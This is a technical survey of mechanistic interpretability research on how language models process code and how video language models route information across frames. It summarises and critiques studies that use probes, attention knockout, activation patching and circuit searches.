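Line breaking is the best candidate for a capability explained from input to output, and it ends with the model choosing a single token. The longest chain of reasoning in these studies is the calculation with the intermediate results 21 and 42, and researchers know those results better than the steps of the calculation. The longest piece of writing is one line of verse. Researchers can explain the plan for its last word and part of how that plan affects the other words.

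A model writes a 200-token function in 200 passes. If attribution graphs gave useful insight into a quarter of them, the same rate as in Haiku, a researcher could expect to understand something about 50 passes and would still have to work out how the passes fit together. Current models write entire programs, run them, read the error messages and revise the code, which can take many thousands of tokens.

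Much of that work is also spread over multiple passes through the network. When Sonnet 4.5 could write out its steps on school mathematics problems, removing the directions that the lens finds hurt its performance much less than when it had to answer immediately. A model can reread the intermediate results it writes down, so explaining a long task means following information through the text as well as through the layers. None of the accounts above does this for more than a line of text.

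## What is known about how models read and write code?

A whole function is too long for current methods to trace token by token, so research on code models has mostly studied smaller things, such as an argument's name, a variable's type or a closing bracket. Code suits this research because a parser, the program that checks whether code follows the rules of its language, can establish its structure exactly. The parser turns a file into a syntax tree, which records how the parts belong together. For the line `if count > 10: return total`, the tree connects `if` with its condition and with the statement it controls. A parser normally finds just one tree for a piece of code, whereas English sentences often allow several readings, and nobody has to label anything by hand.

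Researchers can then compare a head's attention with the tree. *Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding* (2022) takes each pair of connected tokens and counts the head as right if the second token is among the few that get the most attention from the first. *What Do They Capture?* (2022) made a similar comparison for CodeBERT, a relative of BERT for code, and found that the attention of some heads matched the tree well. Connected tokens often stand next to each other, so a head that always attends to the neighbouring token will get many of them right. The researchers therefore also measured whether each head's pattern changed with the content of the code. The pattern of the best-matching head, in layer 11, did change.

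### Argument names in a Python docstring

In 2023, researchers traced a circuit for a small coding task in a transformer with four layers of attention and no MLPs. Many Python functions begin with a docstring, a description that lists each argument on its own line after the marker `:param`. Suppose a function has the arguments `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, and the docstring has covered the first two. After the third `:param`, the model should write `files`, and it did so in about 75 per cent of such examples.

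A model could predict the next argument name in a docstring by counting lines or by looking for names that the docstring hasn't mentioned yet. To isolate a third method, the researchers added extra arguments to the function so that the other two would give wrong answers. The model was then right 56 per cent of the time, and the researchers used activation patching to find how it got those answers.

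1. In the function's definition, two heads in successive layers pass information about `size` to the comma after it and from there to `files`. The position of `files` now holds a trace of the name before it.
2. At the third `:param`, an induction head attends to the name that followed the previous `:param`, which is `size`, and copies information about it to the current position.
3. Two heads in the last layer match these pieces of information, attend to `files` and copy it to the output.

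With only eight heads running, the model chose the right name 42 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. Adding three more heads raised this to 58 per cent, so the original account left out components that matter. One head works in both of the first two steps. At a comma, it usually attends to the tokens just before, and at `:param` it behaves like an induction head. The account explains how the model chooses among the names, but not how it determines that a name should come next. It also covers only one of at least two methods the model seems to use on ordinary docstrings.

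### Variable types in three languages

A variable's type is the kind of value it holds, such as a whole number or a piece of text. In Java, the type comes before the name, as in `int x`, while in Go it comes after, as in `var x int`. A model could use separate heads for each language or the same heads for all of them.

North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo, in *Beyond Syntax* (2025), looked for heads that connect a variable's name with its type. They kept only heads that put their largest weight on the type in every one of their generated examples in Python, Java and Go. Llama 2 7B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-J 6B all had such heads. (Since heads can't look ahead, they can find the type in Go only from a later mention of the variable.)

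The researchers then trained probes to read a variable's type from the residual stream at its name. Probes trained only on Python also worked on Java and Go, with an accuracy of at least 0.91 in all three models. The weakest transfer was from Go to Java in Pythia, at 0.72. So the models represent types similarly across languages. *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (2022), an earlier comparison of models such as StarCoder and CodeLlama, also found that many of the heads involved in the meaning of code were the same across programming languages.

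North and colleagues set these heads' outputs to zero and retested the same probes to find out whether the type information came from the heads. Before this, each probe had an accuracy of 1.00 on its own language.

| Model without its type heads | Python | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The Python probes' performance fell sharply in every model. North and colleagues wonder whether models translate all code into something like Python before working on it, but Llama 2 doesn't fit this idea well, because its Go probes' performance fell even more. The experiment measured only the probes, so it doesn't show whether the models would make more mistakes with types in the code they write.

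### Neurons for one language or for all

Neurons are harder to assign to a language. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, studied the MLP neurons of CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven programming languages and English. For each neuron, they measured how often it was active in each language, scaled these rates to add up to one, and calculated the entropy

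H = −Σ p log p

where p is the scaled rate for one language. A neuron that is active only in Python has an entropy of 0. One that is active equally often in all twelve languages has an entropy of log 12, or about 2.5. The researchers counted neurons with low entropy as specific to a language, provided they were active often enough.

When Kargaran and colleagues switched off neurons tied to one language in Llama 3.1, predictions got worse mainly in that language, except for Java and C#, whose neurons were hard to separate from those of other languages. In CodeLlama, the team could clearly separate neurons only for English. They suspect that CodeLlama's heavy training on code led it to share more neurons between programming languages.

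The team also had the two models translate short programs between seven languages, and decoded the residual stream at each layer as though it were the last. From about the middle layers on, words from English and other programming languages appeared before the correct token replaced them. For example, when CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, the position of Rust's range operator, `..`, decoded to "until" and "through". The result is stronger evidence that the models share concepts between languages than that they use English internally, because English has far more words than any programming language, and many of them, such as "if" and "while", are also keywords.

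In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) found that the entropy method did much worse when they had Llama 3.1 8B write programs than when they measured its predictions. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of the model's three attempts passed the tests. Switching off the 1,693 "Java" neurons slightly raised the share of Java problems solved, from 49.4 to 51.5 per cent. Switching off the 2,752 "Python" neurons lowered the share for Python from 46.3 to 42.8 per cent, but it lowered the share for JavaScript much more, from 40.9 to 26.0 per cent.

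Yin and colleagues propose a different score, which multiplies a neuron's activity by how sensitive the prediction error is to that activity. A neuron counts as specific to a language if its score for that language is at least 1.5 times its score for any other. They report that switching off a language's neurons sharply reduced performance in that language and had little effect on the others, in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. This suggests that the earlier neurons were active in a language without being important for writing it. The new score has its own bias. It identified 4,656 neurons for Python in Llama and only 315 for Go, partly because Python produces stronger activity overall.

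### Recurring attention patterns in StarCoder2

In all this work, researchers started from something they expected to find. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) instead looked for any attention patterns that recur when models process real Java files. They studied StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. StarCoder2's developers have disclosed its training data, so the team could choose files that the models had not been trained on.

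An attention pattern over 256 tokens is a 256-by-256 grid of weights, which can be treated as a greyscale picture. The team trained a masked autoencoder, a network from image research that learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and called it AP-MAE. It divides the grid into 64 squares, 28 of which are always empty because they represent attention to later tokens. The network receives half of the remaining squares and reconstructs the others. Since a few tokens usually get most of the weight, the team first took the logarithm of every weight to bring large and small values closer together. Without this step, the reconstructions were poor.

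To collect patterns for training, Katzy and colleagues hid three to ten tokens at a random place in a file and had StarCoder2 fill the gap. They kept only the patterns from correct answers, because wrong answers might produce unusual patterns that would disrupt training. AP-MAE trained on 72 million patterns in less than 100 hours of GPU time. A version trained on one StarCoder2 model also worked on the other two, with average errors of about 0.008 to 0.010, compared with 0.007 to 0.008 when the training and test model were the same.

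The team then used syntax trees to collect nine specific kinds of gap:

- names of variables and other items
- true/false values, text and numbers
- logical, arithmetic and assignment operators
- closing brackets
- line endings.

They also hid random spans of code and, as a further control, gave the models random tokens in place of code. For each kind of gap, they took 10,000 examples, half of which the model had completed correctly. AP-MAE summarised each pattern as 512 numbers, and a clustering program sorted every head's patterns into groups by similarity.

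Some groups had the diagonal stripes of induction heads, and others had vertical lines, where many positions attend to one token. The team also found squares of various sizes that they had not seen in earlier research. They did not appear when the input was random tokens, which suggests that the squares reflect something in the code, but the team did not establish what. Grouping similar pictures does not provide a rule for the patterns, whereas the short Python programs that Hayes and colleagues used in place of attention patterns do.

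#### Predicting mistakes

If a model's attention differs when it makes a mistake, researchers should be able to detect the mistake from its attention patterns without knowing the right answer. Katzy and colleagues trained a standard classifier to predict whether a completion was correct, using only the group that each attention head's pattern belonged to. Half of the examples were correct, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

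The classifier did best on line endings in the 15-billion-parameter model, where it was right in just over 70 per cent of cases. For names, text and true/false values it was right in only 55 to 60 per cent, about the same as for random gaps. The patterns therefore contain some information about mistakes, but not much. The team doesn't compare the classifier with the probability StarCoder2 assigns to its answer, which requires no extra network and might predict mistakes just as well.

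#### Removing heads

The classifier relied heavily on a few heads, which differed from task to task. Katzy and colleagues set the outputs of these heads to zero and had the model complete 2,000 examples again, 1,000 it had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. Removing a few heads often helped. The best result was for line endings in the largest model, where correct completions rose by 271, the 13.6 per cent gain reported in the paper's abstract.

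This gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because half of the examples were wrong by design. Suppose the removal corrected 300 wrong completions and spoiled 29 right ones, for the same net gain of 271. If the model normally gets 90 per cent right, the same removal would correct 30 and spoil 26 in 1,000 ordinary completions, a net gain of only 4. The paper gives only the net change, so the real figures could be better or worse than these invented ones.

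Accuracy also rose at first when the team removed the heads most associated with correct answers. The classifier's scores therefore identify heads that affect accuracy, but don't reliably distinguish helpful heads from harmful ones. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) describes a harmful head in layer 27 of a code model that raises the score for two closing brackets even when the code needs three or four.

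Removing too many of the selected heads made performance collapse. In the smallest model, which has 720 heads, this happened on text values after the team removed 200 heads associated with correct answers, or 100 associated with wrong ones. For line endings, it took twice as many. Every completion was then wrong. Removing random heads made the model worse only gradually.

Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits compete to produce the answer, though they say this needs more research. If so, removing a few heads would settle the competition, and the collapse would come when the last working circuit breaks. Another possible explanation is that the model stopped producing sensible code of any kind, which one could check by reading its output. The team presents AP-MAE as a way to choose which heads to study more closely that takes little computation, and the results support that more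 modest use.

### What a variable is for

To continue a loop sensibly, a model needs to know each variable's role as well as its type. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, using eleven roles from research on how people program. For example, a stepper runs through predictable values, a gatherer accumulates contributions, and a most-wanted holder keeps the best value so far. Code for the same role can look quite different. Both `best = max(best, x)` and `if x > best: best = x` make `best` a most-wanted holder.

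The researchers wrote rules for recognising the roles in a parser-like analysis of the code and applied these rules to 126,926 files in five languages. On 660 variables that people also labelled, about 86 per cent of the roles the rules assigned were correct, but the rules missed about a third of the roles people found.

They then trained probes on the residual streams of five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each test pair contained a variable with a given role and a similar variable without it. The probes reached an average precision of 0.90, where 0.50 is chance. Individual sparse autoencoder features reached only 0.72, so a single feature rarely captures a whole role.

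To check whether the probes relied on descriptive names such as `total` and `best`, the researchers replaced these with neutral names, which made little difference. In a harder test, they edited the code so that the variable kept its name but lost its role, as when `best = max(best, x)` becomes `best = x`. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81 to 88 per cent of pairs, compared with 75 per cent for a simple classifier that saw only the text of the code. But with the usual cut-off between yes and no, the probes still assigned the lost role to 68 to 71 per cent of the edited variables.

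In the most important test, Vasson and colleagues checked whether the models use this information when they write code. They removed the direction of a feature associated with a role in three Gemma models and had the models solve short Python problems.

| Model | Cases tested | Role disappeared | Role disappeared and program passed its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 91 | 41 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 109 | 72 | 4 |
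| Gemma 3 12B | 187 | 131 | 15 |

In most cases, the role disappeared but the program also stopped working. Changes that removed the role and left the program working were rare, and not clearly more common than when the researchers removed random directions. For the features they examined most closely in Gemma 2 2B, adding a feature produced a missing role in only 10 to 19 per cent of cases. By Harding's criteria, the probes show that the models' activity carries information about variable roles. These interventions give only weak evidence that the models use that information, although better-chosen directions might give a different result.

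### Why further training made a model better

Programs store values under names and look them up later, and research has found that models given extra training on code are also better at keeping track of objects in English. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) investigated what changes inside a model when it improves at this. The study compared Llama-7B with three versions that were fine-tuned (trained further) on conversations and arithmetic instead of code.

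The task described seven boxes, in sentences such as "The apple is in Box F", and then asked what one of them contained. In Llama-7B, 72 attention heads, with all MLPs still running, could do the task as well as the whole model. The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in the other versions of the model.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
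| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, small added matrices | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored close to zero. Arithmetic training therefore left the old circuit in place and made it more accurate. Separate searches in Goat and FLoat found larger circuits, of 175 heads, that roughly included the original heads.

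The circuit works mainly with positions. Some heads find where in the text the requested box appeared and pass that position to the last token. A final group uses the position to attend to the object, such as "apple", and copies it to the output. Patching showed that each group of heads did the same job before and after fine-tuning. The heads that Lee and colleagues studied in newer models also used the object's identity.

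To locate the improvement, Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model on the same text and copied each group's output from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the final group's output raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. This is limited evidence of where the improvement occurred, because the final group's output also reflects any improvement in the earlier groups. Copying only the output of the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy substantially, which is better evidence that fine-tuning improved the information about where to look.

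This explains part of an improvement on one task, in models from one family. The same explanation may hold for models that improved by learning to code, but these experiments did not include any.

### Debugging and changes across several files

Researchers can describe a route from input to output for argument names, but only in a tiny model. In larger models, they can identify attention heads involved in handling types. They can also show that a model contains information about a variable's role, but not how the model computes that information or uses it to generate the next line. None of this work explains how a model selects the algorithm for a function.

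Debugging also requires a model to represent what the program does and what it should do, and to find where the two differ. Vasson and colleagues mention studies that used an artificial programming language and recovered a program's intermediate states from a model's activity, and others that repaired wrong type predictions by changing the activity. In other work they cite, features that predicted whether code was correct were of limited use for making it correct. Any of these findings might contribute to an account of debugging, but they don't describe how a model finds and fixes a fault.

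Researchers are further from explaining how models make changes across a repository, the collection of files that make up a software project. Such a change can involve finding a function in one file, working out which other files depend on it and editing them all consistently. AP-MAE covered 256 tokens at a time, and the variable-role rules deal with single files. No title in Vasson and colleagues' list of references, which runs to September 2026, mentions debugging, repair or repositories. Titles alone can't prove that no one has studied these subjects, but the list includes many mechanistic studies of smaller coding tasks.

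## What is known about how models follow a video?

Researchers who study code can compare a model's attention with a syntax tree, but video has no equally exact structure to compare it with. A single frame also often isn't enough to answer a question about a video. For example, a picture of someone halfway out of a chair doesn't show whether the person is standing up or sitting down. A model has to compare several frames and keep track of their order to tell which it is.

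### From frames to tokens

Most video language models join an image network, called the vision encoder, to an ordinary language model. Software picks frames at equal intervals and cuts each one into small square patches. The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, and a small network converts these vectors into the format of the language model's embeddings. The language model then receives one sequence of tokens, with the video before the question.

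The main model in *Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025) takes eight frames from each video. Its encoder divides each frame into a grid of 24 by 24 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 12 by 12, so each frame becomes 144 tokens and the video becomes 1,152. In a ten-second clip, the frames are more than a second apart, and the model receives nothing from the time between them.

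Attention has to make three kinds of link between these tokens. Links within a frame can connect a hand with the cup it holds. Links between frames can connect the cup with the same cup a second later. Links from the question to the video let its words use information from the relevant patches. For a question of 100 tokens, one layer of this model has the following numbers of possible links, counting each token's link to itself.

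| Kind of link | Number |
|---|---|
| Within a frame | 83,520 |
| Between frames | 580,608 |
| From question to video | 115,200 |

Each token can use information only from earlier positions, and the video comes before the question. The layers therefore compute the same thing at the video tokens for every question about that video. The model can select the information relevant to a particular question only at later tokens.

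### Blocking the links

Attention knockout blocks attention between chosen groups of tokens in chosen layers. Researchers add minus infinity to the scores for those connections before the softmax, so their weights become zero and the remaining weights grow to sum to 1. If a head has weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 on three positions, blocking the third raises the other two to 0.50 each.

Gou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions*, used three kinds of knockout. Temporal knockout blocks attention between frames, spatial knockout blocks it within each frame, and language-to-video knockout stops the text tokens from attending to the video. They tested four models (LongVA, InternVideo2.5, LLaVA-Video and LLaVA-OneVision), each with about 7 billion parameters, using 32 frames per video. The questions came from three benchmarks. Video-MME has videos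 up to an hour long, MVBench has 20 tasks about short clips, and EgoSchema has three-minute first-person videos.

With language-to-video knockout in every layer, the models kept between 48 and 70 per cent of their normal performance. They had no access to the video, so this remainder comes from guessing, general knowledge and hints in the wording. The lowest figure was for LLaVA-Video on EgoSchema, which implies that its accuracy fell from 58.4 per cent to about 28 per cent. Guessing among EgoSchema's five options would give 20 per cent.

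When Gou and colleagues blocked these links only after the first 60 per cent of the layers, performance hardly changed, so the necessary information from the video had evidently reached the text tokens by then. Allowing access between 50 and 60 per cent of the depth improved performance the most, which suggests that a few middle layers transfer much of this information.

Temporal and spatial knockout reduced performance surprisingly little, even when applied in every layer. The paper shows these results only in charts and describes the loss as minimal. In a related test, the team restricted video tokens' attention to their own frames in the first eight layers and removed the tokens after layer 18. This cut the computation for attention to 37.1 per cent of the original. LLaVA-Video's scores fell from 62.4 to 60.0 on Video-MME, from 61.1 to 60.8 on MVBench and from 58.4 to 58.2 on EgoSchema.

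A model can follow a video even when the frames cannot exchange information, because the question tokens can still attend to every frame, and each token's position indicates which frame came earlier. Gou and colleagues conclude that these models understand space and time mainly through the question's attention to the video.

### The route through the layers

Kim and colleagues came to a different conclusion about links between frames. They took LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model for still images, and trained it further on about 874,000 video examples. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly, drawn from five tasks in TVBench, a benchmark designed so that a single frame is rarely enough to find the answer. They usually blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time, because information easily bypassed a block in a single layer.

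To test how much the model relied on links between frames, researchers blocked these links in half of its 32 layers. The table shows the percentage of previously correct answers that the model then got wrong. The last column shows the percentage it would have got wrong by guessing, for comparison.

| Task | Layers 1–16 blocked | Layers 17–32 blocked | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling an action from its opposite | 24.1 | 0.5 | 50 |
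| Saying which action came first | 20.2 | 0.7 | 50 |
| Ordering two scenes | 18.0 | 0.8 | 50 |
| Direction of a moving object | 44.8 | 1.7 | 75 |
| Number of moving objects | 60.8 | 1.2 | 75 |

Without the early links, the model described a person standing up as sitting down on a chair, and a sphere moving right as moving left. Similar knockouts mostly had little effect on the original image model, so the training on video must have created this dependence. Performance on the first three tasks, though, fell less than half as far as it would have if the model had been guessing. The model could still put many events in order without comparing frames early on. Performance on motion fell more, perhaps because following an object requires matching its patches from one frame to the next.

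The later stages overlap. Information passes from the video to the question mainly in layers 6 to 20, and from the question to the last token in layers 16 to 25. In multiple-choice questions, most of this information reaches the last token through the words of the correct option, such as "Wear jacket". For the two tasks about moving objects, the information first goes through the part of the question that names the object. The probability of the correct option starts to rise sharply at about layer 20. This process resembles the multiple-choice mechanism in Claude Haiku 3.5, where certain heads find an option that the model has already marked as correct.

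Kim and colleagues also decoded the residual stream at the video tokens into words, using a 13-billion-parameter version of the model. Words for things and places, such as "door" and "bag", appeared in very early layers, while words for actions, such as "open" and "sit", appeared from the middle layers on. In one example, the word "begins" in a question attended to an object at the start of the video, and "ends" attended to objects at the end. When the team blocked links between frames, both words attended to the nearest video tokens. The heatmaps showing this attention are a few chosen examples, but they fit the knockout results.

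#### How many links could go

If this description of the route is right, the model should work with only the links along it. Kim and colleagues kept attention between frames in layers 6 to 15, from video to question in layers 6 to 20, and from question to last token in layers 16 to 25. They blocked almost all other attention, including all direct attention from the last token to the video. This removed 58 per cent of all attention links in the 7-billion-parameter model. They adjusted the layer ranges slightly for three other models.

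| Model | Links removed | TVBench score, all links | Only the chosen links | Same number, random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, trained on video | 58% | 51.5 | 51.2 | 40.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B, trained on video | 56% | 55.1 | 54.6 | 41.5 |
| Mini-InternVL-4B, trained on video | 60% | 56.0 | 56.0 | 41.0 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 42% | 55.2 | 57.2 | 22.2 |

(The percentage for the 13-billion-parameter model follows from the paper's counts of links, which do not match the percentage it prints.)

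The team had chosen the layers using one TVBench task, so other benchmarks are a better test. On TOMATO, another benchmark about events over time, no model's score fell by more than one point. On a set of questions about long videos, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 46.1 to 45.5. By the standards for circuits, the route is faithful in a coarse sense and holds on new inputs, but it still contains 42 per cent of the links and every MLP. Roughly 12.8 million of the 14.9 million links that the team removed were links between frames, which 22 of the 32 layers lost.

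#### Do frames need to exchange information?

In both studies, information from the video has reached the text tokens by about 60 per cent of the way through the model. The studies reach different conclusions about whether attention between frames matters, but they used different models and different questions. Kim and colleagues tried two types of question from Video-MME and found that blocking attention between frames clearly hurt the recognition of actions, but had a much smaller average effect on questions about space. The effect was also smaller for long videos.

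Testing only the questions a model first answered correctly also exaggerates the difference. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 two-option questions right, and a knockout reverses one answer in five. Twelve right answers become wrong and eight wrong ones become right, so the score falls by only 4 points. On the 60 questions it first got right, the loss is 20 per cent. This could explain part of the disagreement, though probably not losses as large as 60.8 per cent. Running both sets of tests on the same models and questions would show how much of the disagreement remains.

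Later work has looked at what happens after information from the video has reached the text. *Before It Fades* (2026) blocked all of the last token's attention in one layer at a time and found where the last token draws most on information about time. That information faded in later layers, and strengthening it there improved answers about time in all the models tested, with little effect on other questions.

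#### Longer answers

These results all concern the choice of one answer, but Kim and colleagues also studied descriptions such as "A boy swings a bat and runs to the bases". They measured what the model needed to write each verb. For "swings", it relied mainly on information from the video that had passed through the question. For later verbs, it relied less on the question and more on the verbs it had already written, which also carried information from the video. The experiment covered up to three earlier verbs. It is one of the few attempts to trace information through a model's own output.

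### Strike or gutter ball

Knockout leaves the contents of the stream unexamined. Chereddy (2026), in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, tried to find the outcome of an action in those contents. The model was ViViT, a 12-layer transformer that assigns a video to one of 400 types of action and has no language model attached. Each of its tokens is a patch spanning two frames. Chereddy used two ten-second videos of bowling, one in which the ball hits the pins and one in which it rolls into the gutter. The model correctly labels both "bowling", so its output does not show whether it distinguishes them.

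Linear probes separated the two videos perfectly from the start of the network. Chereddy treats this as a failed experiment because the probes could have used any superficial difference between the recordings. Chereddy then subtracted the model's activity on one video from its activity on the other and measured the length of the difference. It grew from about 75 at layer 5 to over 250 in the last layer, which Chereddy interprets as the model gradually amplifying a signal for success or failure. The difference may also have grown because the model's activity vectors often get longer as each layer adds to them.

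Chereddy then removed the 10% of tokens that contributed most to the label "bowling". The label's score for the strike fell only from 17.0 to 16.7, so many other parts of the picture also support the label.

The main evidence comes from activation patching. Chereddy copied the output of one attention or MLP block from the run on the strike video into the run on the gutter ball video, and measured how much this changed the last layer, as a percentage of the original difference between the videos. In layers 4 to 10, attention blocks had an effect of 38 to 54 per cent and MLP blocks 42 to 60 per cent. The MLP block had the larger effect in layers 4 to 9, and the attention block did in layer 10. Chereddy concludes that attention gathers the evidence and MLPs combine it into the idea of success.

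This conclusion goes well beyond the measurements. The formula compares the lengths of the two changes and checks only whether they point in broadly the same direction. Suppose the difference between the videos is (10, 0) and a patch changes the last layer by (1, 5). The patch's change has a length of 5.1, so the formula gives 51 per cent, although the patch has moved the model only a tenth of the way towards the strike. A larger effect from MLPs also doesn't show that they combine evidence, because the experiment did not examine what either kind of block reads or writes.

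The evidence also comes from only one pair of videos. Chereddy acknowledges that the signal might depend on the background or other details of these two recordings. Testing many strikes and gutter balls filmed in different places would help rule this out. Even then, the signal could explain a capability only if the model used it for something, and here the model gives the same label with or without the signal.

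### What reinforcement learning changes

A model can fail at a visual task because its encoder misses something or because its language model doesn't use what the encoder provides. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined which of these two parts improves during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and receives rewards for success. The study used still images from games and a simulated house, so it provides only indirect evidence about video.

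Researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, make the number 12 from playing cards, push boxes onto targets and find objects in a room. Its success rate rose from under 2 per cent to 81 per cent in the card game and from 16 per cent to 78 per cent on the lake. Its accuracy on simple questions about the images, such as how many holes the lake had, also rose by up to about 11 percentage points.

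Probes showed that the change had happened in the language model rather than the encoder. On the lake, a probe could read the number of holes from the encoder's output about 66 to 69 per cent of the time throughout training, while accuracy at layer 17 of the language model rose from 81 to 93 per cent. In the box game, accuracy stayed at 21 to 24 per cent in the encoder and rose from 48 to 64 per cent at layer 17.

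Training shifted attention slightly towards the images. Before training, the average text token received 2.70 times the average attention for all tokens, and the average image token 0.34 times. After training, the figures were 2.66 and 0.36. To test whether such a shift could improve the answers, Zhang and colleagues added a constant to the attention scores of image tokens in the later half of the untrained model's layers, which mildly increases attention to those tokens instead of blocking it as knockout does.

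| Task | Untrained model | More attention to image | More attention to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting holes | 28.9 | 33.9 | 23.3 |
| Reading cards | 82.2 | 83.3 | 77.8 |
| Counting boxes | 25.0 | 27.9 | 24.3 |
| Recognising objects | 78.8 | 80.5 | 78.8 |

The direction is consistent, but the gains are small. The percentages for counting holes would fit a test set of 180 images, which would mean the extra attention produced nine more right answers. Zhang and colleagues call attention a contributing mechanism, which seems fair. Most of the improvement in playing the games must have other causes, since planning a route takes more than counting holes.

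Some evidence suggests a similar bottleneck in video. *SPOD* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that weaknesses in reasoning about time may come from the language model rather than the encoder. But where the bottleneck lies depends on the task. *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment* (2026) tested whether models could match assembly diagrams with videos of the same step. In three of four models, a probe on the encoder's output distinguished between steps of a video no better than chance. Extra attention to the video would not help much if the encoder had never captured the difference between steps.

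### A route is not yet an explanation

Knockout can show that information has to pass from the video to the question by layer 20, but not what that information is. An explanation of how a model recognises standing up must identify the features for a seated and a standing person, show how the model represents their order, and describe the step that turns the two into "stand up". It should then predict what happens when researchers change one of these. For example, if they swap the order of the two postures inside the model, it should produce "sit down".

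When Kim and colleagues blocked links between frames, the model gave opposite answers, but their account predicts only that the answer will get worse, not which wrong answer the model will give. The account of line breaking in Haiku is much more specific. It describes how attention heads compare two counts, which led researchers to expect that "@@" would disrupt those heads.

The same limit applies to patching when researchers use it only to find a location. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control robots. Reversing a direction in the instruction, such as "left" to "right", had one of the largest effects on the robots' planned movements, and the team identified the layers most sensitive to it. They note that such experiments can show whether the instruction affects the movement, and in which layers, but not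 whether the model understood the instruction correctly.

*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports "temporal IDs" in LLaVA-Video, patterns of activity that mark position in time, and uses them to steer the model's answers about a video. This is similar to replacing "spider" with "ant" in a Claude model. It identifies a variable that the model uses, which knockout alone cannot do. A full explanation of how the model follows an event would also need to show how it computes that variable from pixels and uses it to produce an answer.

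### Do the same heads serve code, text and video?

No published study appears to have tested whether the same heads or circuits serve all three. The closest experiments compare text with still images.

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three models five tasks, each in an image form and a text form. For example, a model had to count the bananas in a picture or the word "banana" in a list. For each form, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that recovered more than 80 per cent of the model's performance. The image and text circuits shared only 18 per cent of their components on average. Where the model processes the picture or the list, the overlap was close to zero after correcting for chance. It was 12 per cent at the words of the question and 38 per cent at the last token.

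The researchers then swapped parts of the two circuits. Swapping the parts that process the question or produce the answer made little difference, so different components can evidently do the same job. Swapping the parts that process the picture or list hurt performance a lot. The low overlap may also understate how much the two forms share, because the search returns one sufficient circuit and a model may contain several.

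Heads that find relevant material in long documents overlap more between text and images. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues identified such heads in six models by measuring how strongly each head attends from the question to a relevant passage or picture among many distractors. Some heads worked for both text and images, while others worked for only one. When the passage appeared as a picture of text, the model mostly used its text heads. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) found that most retrieval heads work for both, though some of the highest-ranked ones do not.

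Many of these heads formed before the model learned to process images. Of the 58 strongest text-retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, 46 were already among the strongest in the text-only model Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-VL's score on questions about long documents fell from 48.2 to 5.7 when Li and colleagues switched off the retrieval heads, and to 32.2 when they switched off random heads instead.

These results make it plausible that some attention heads for finding information would also work on video and code, while the parts that process the raw input would differ. Researchers could test this directly by giving one model the same problem in three forms, such as tracking the order of events in a story, steps in a program and events in a video. They could then find the heads that matter for one form and check whether removing them also harms the other two. Similar-looking attention patterns would not be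 enough evidence, because a diagonal stripe in a code model and one in a video model could come from quite different matches.

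## Do explanations hold for other inputs and other models?

Researchers usually test a circuit on one kind of input in one trained network. A circuit that passes can still fail to explain the capability in three ways. Another circuit in the same model may reproduce the behaviour equally well, the model may use different components when the input changes, or a model retrained from scratch may do the task differently.

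### Two circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for alternative circuits. They worked mainly with GPT-2 and the name-completion task. They treated the model as a network of roughly 32,500 edges, where an edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another. An automatic search gave each edge an adjustable score and changed the scores to minimise

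L = L_fidelity + λ₁L_sparsity + λ₂L_complete + λ₃L_overlap

The first term penalises wrong answers from the circuit, the second penalises large circuits, and L_complete penalises a circuit if the rest of the model can do the task without it. The overlap term, which was new, penalises every edge that the next search reuses from the circuit already found.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
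| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

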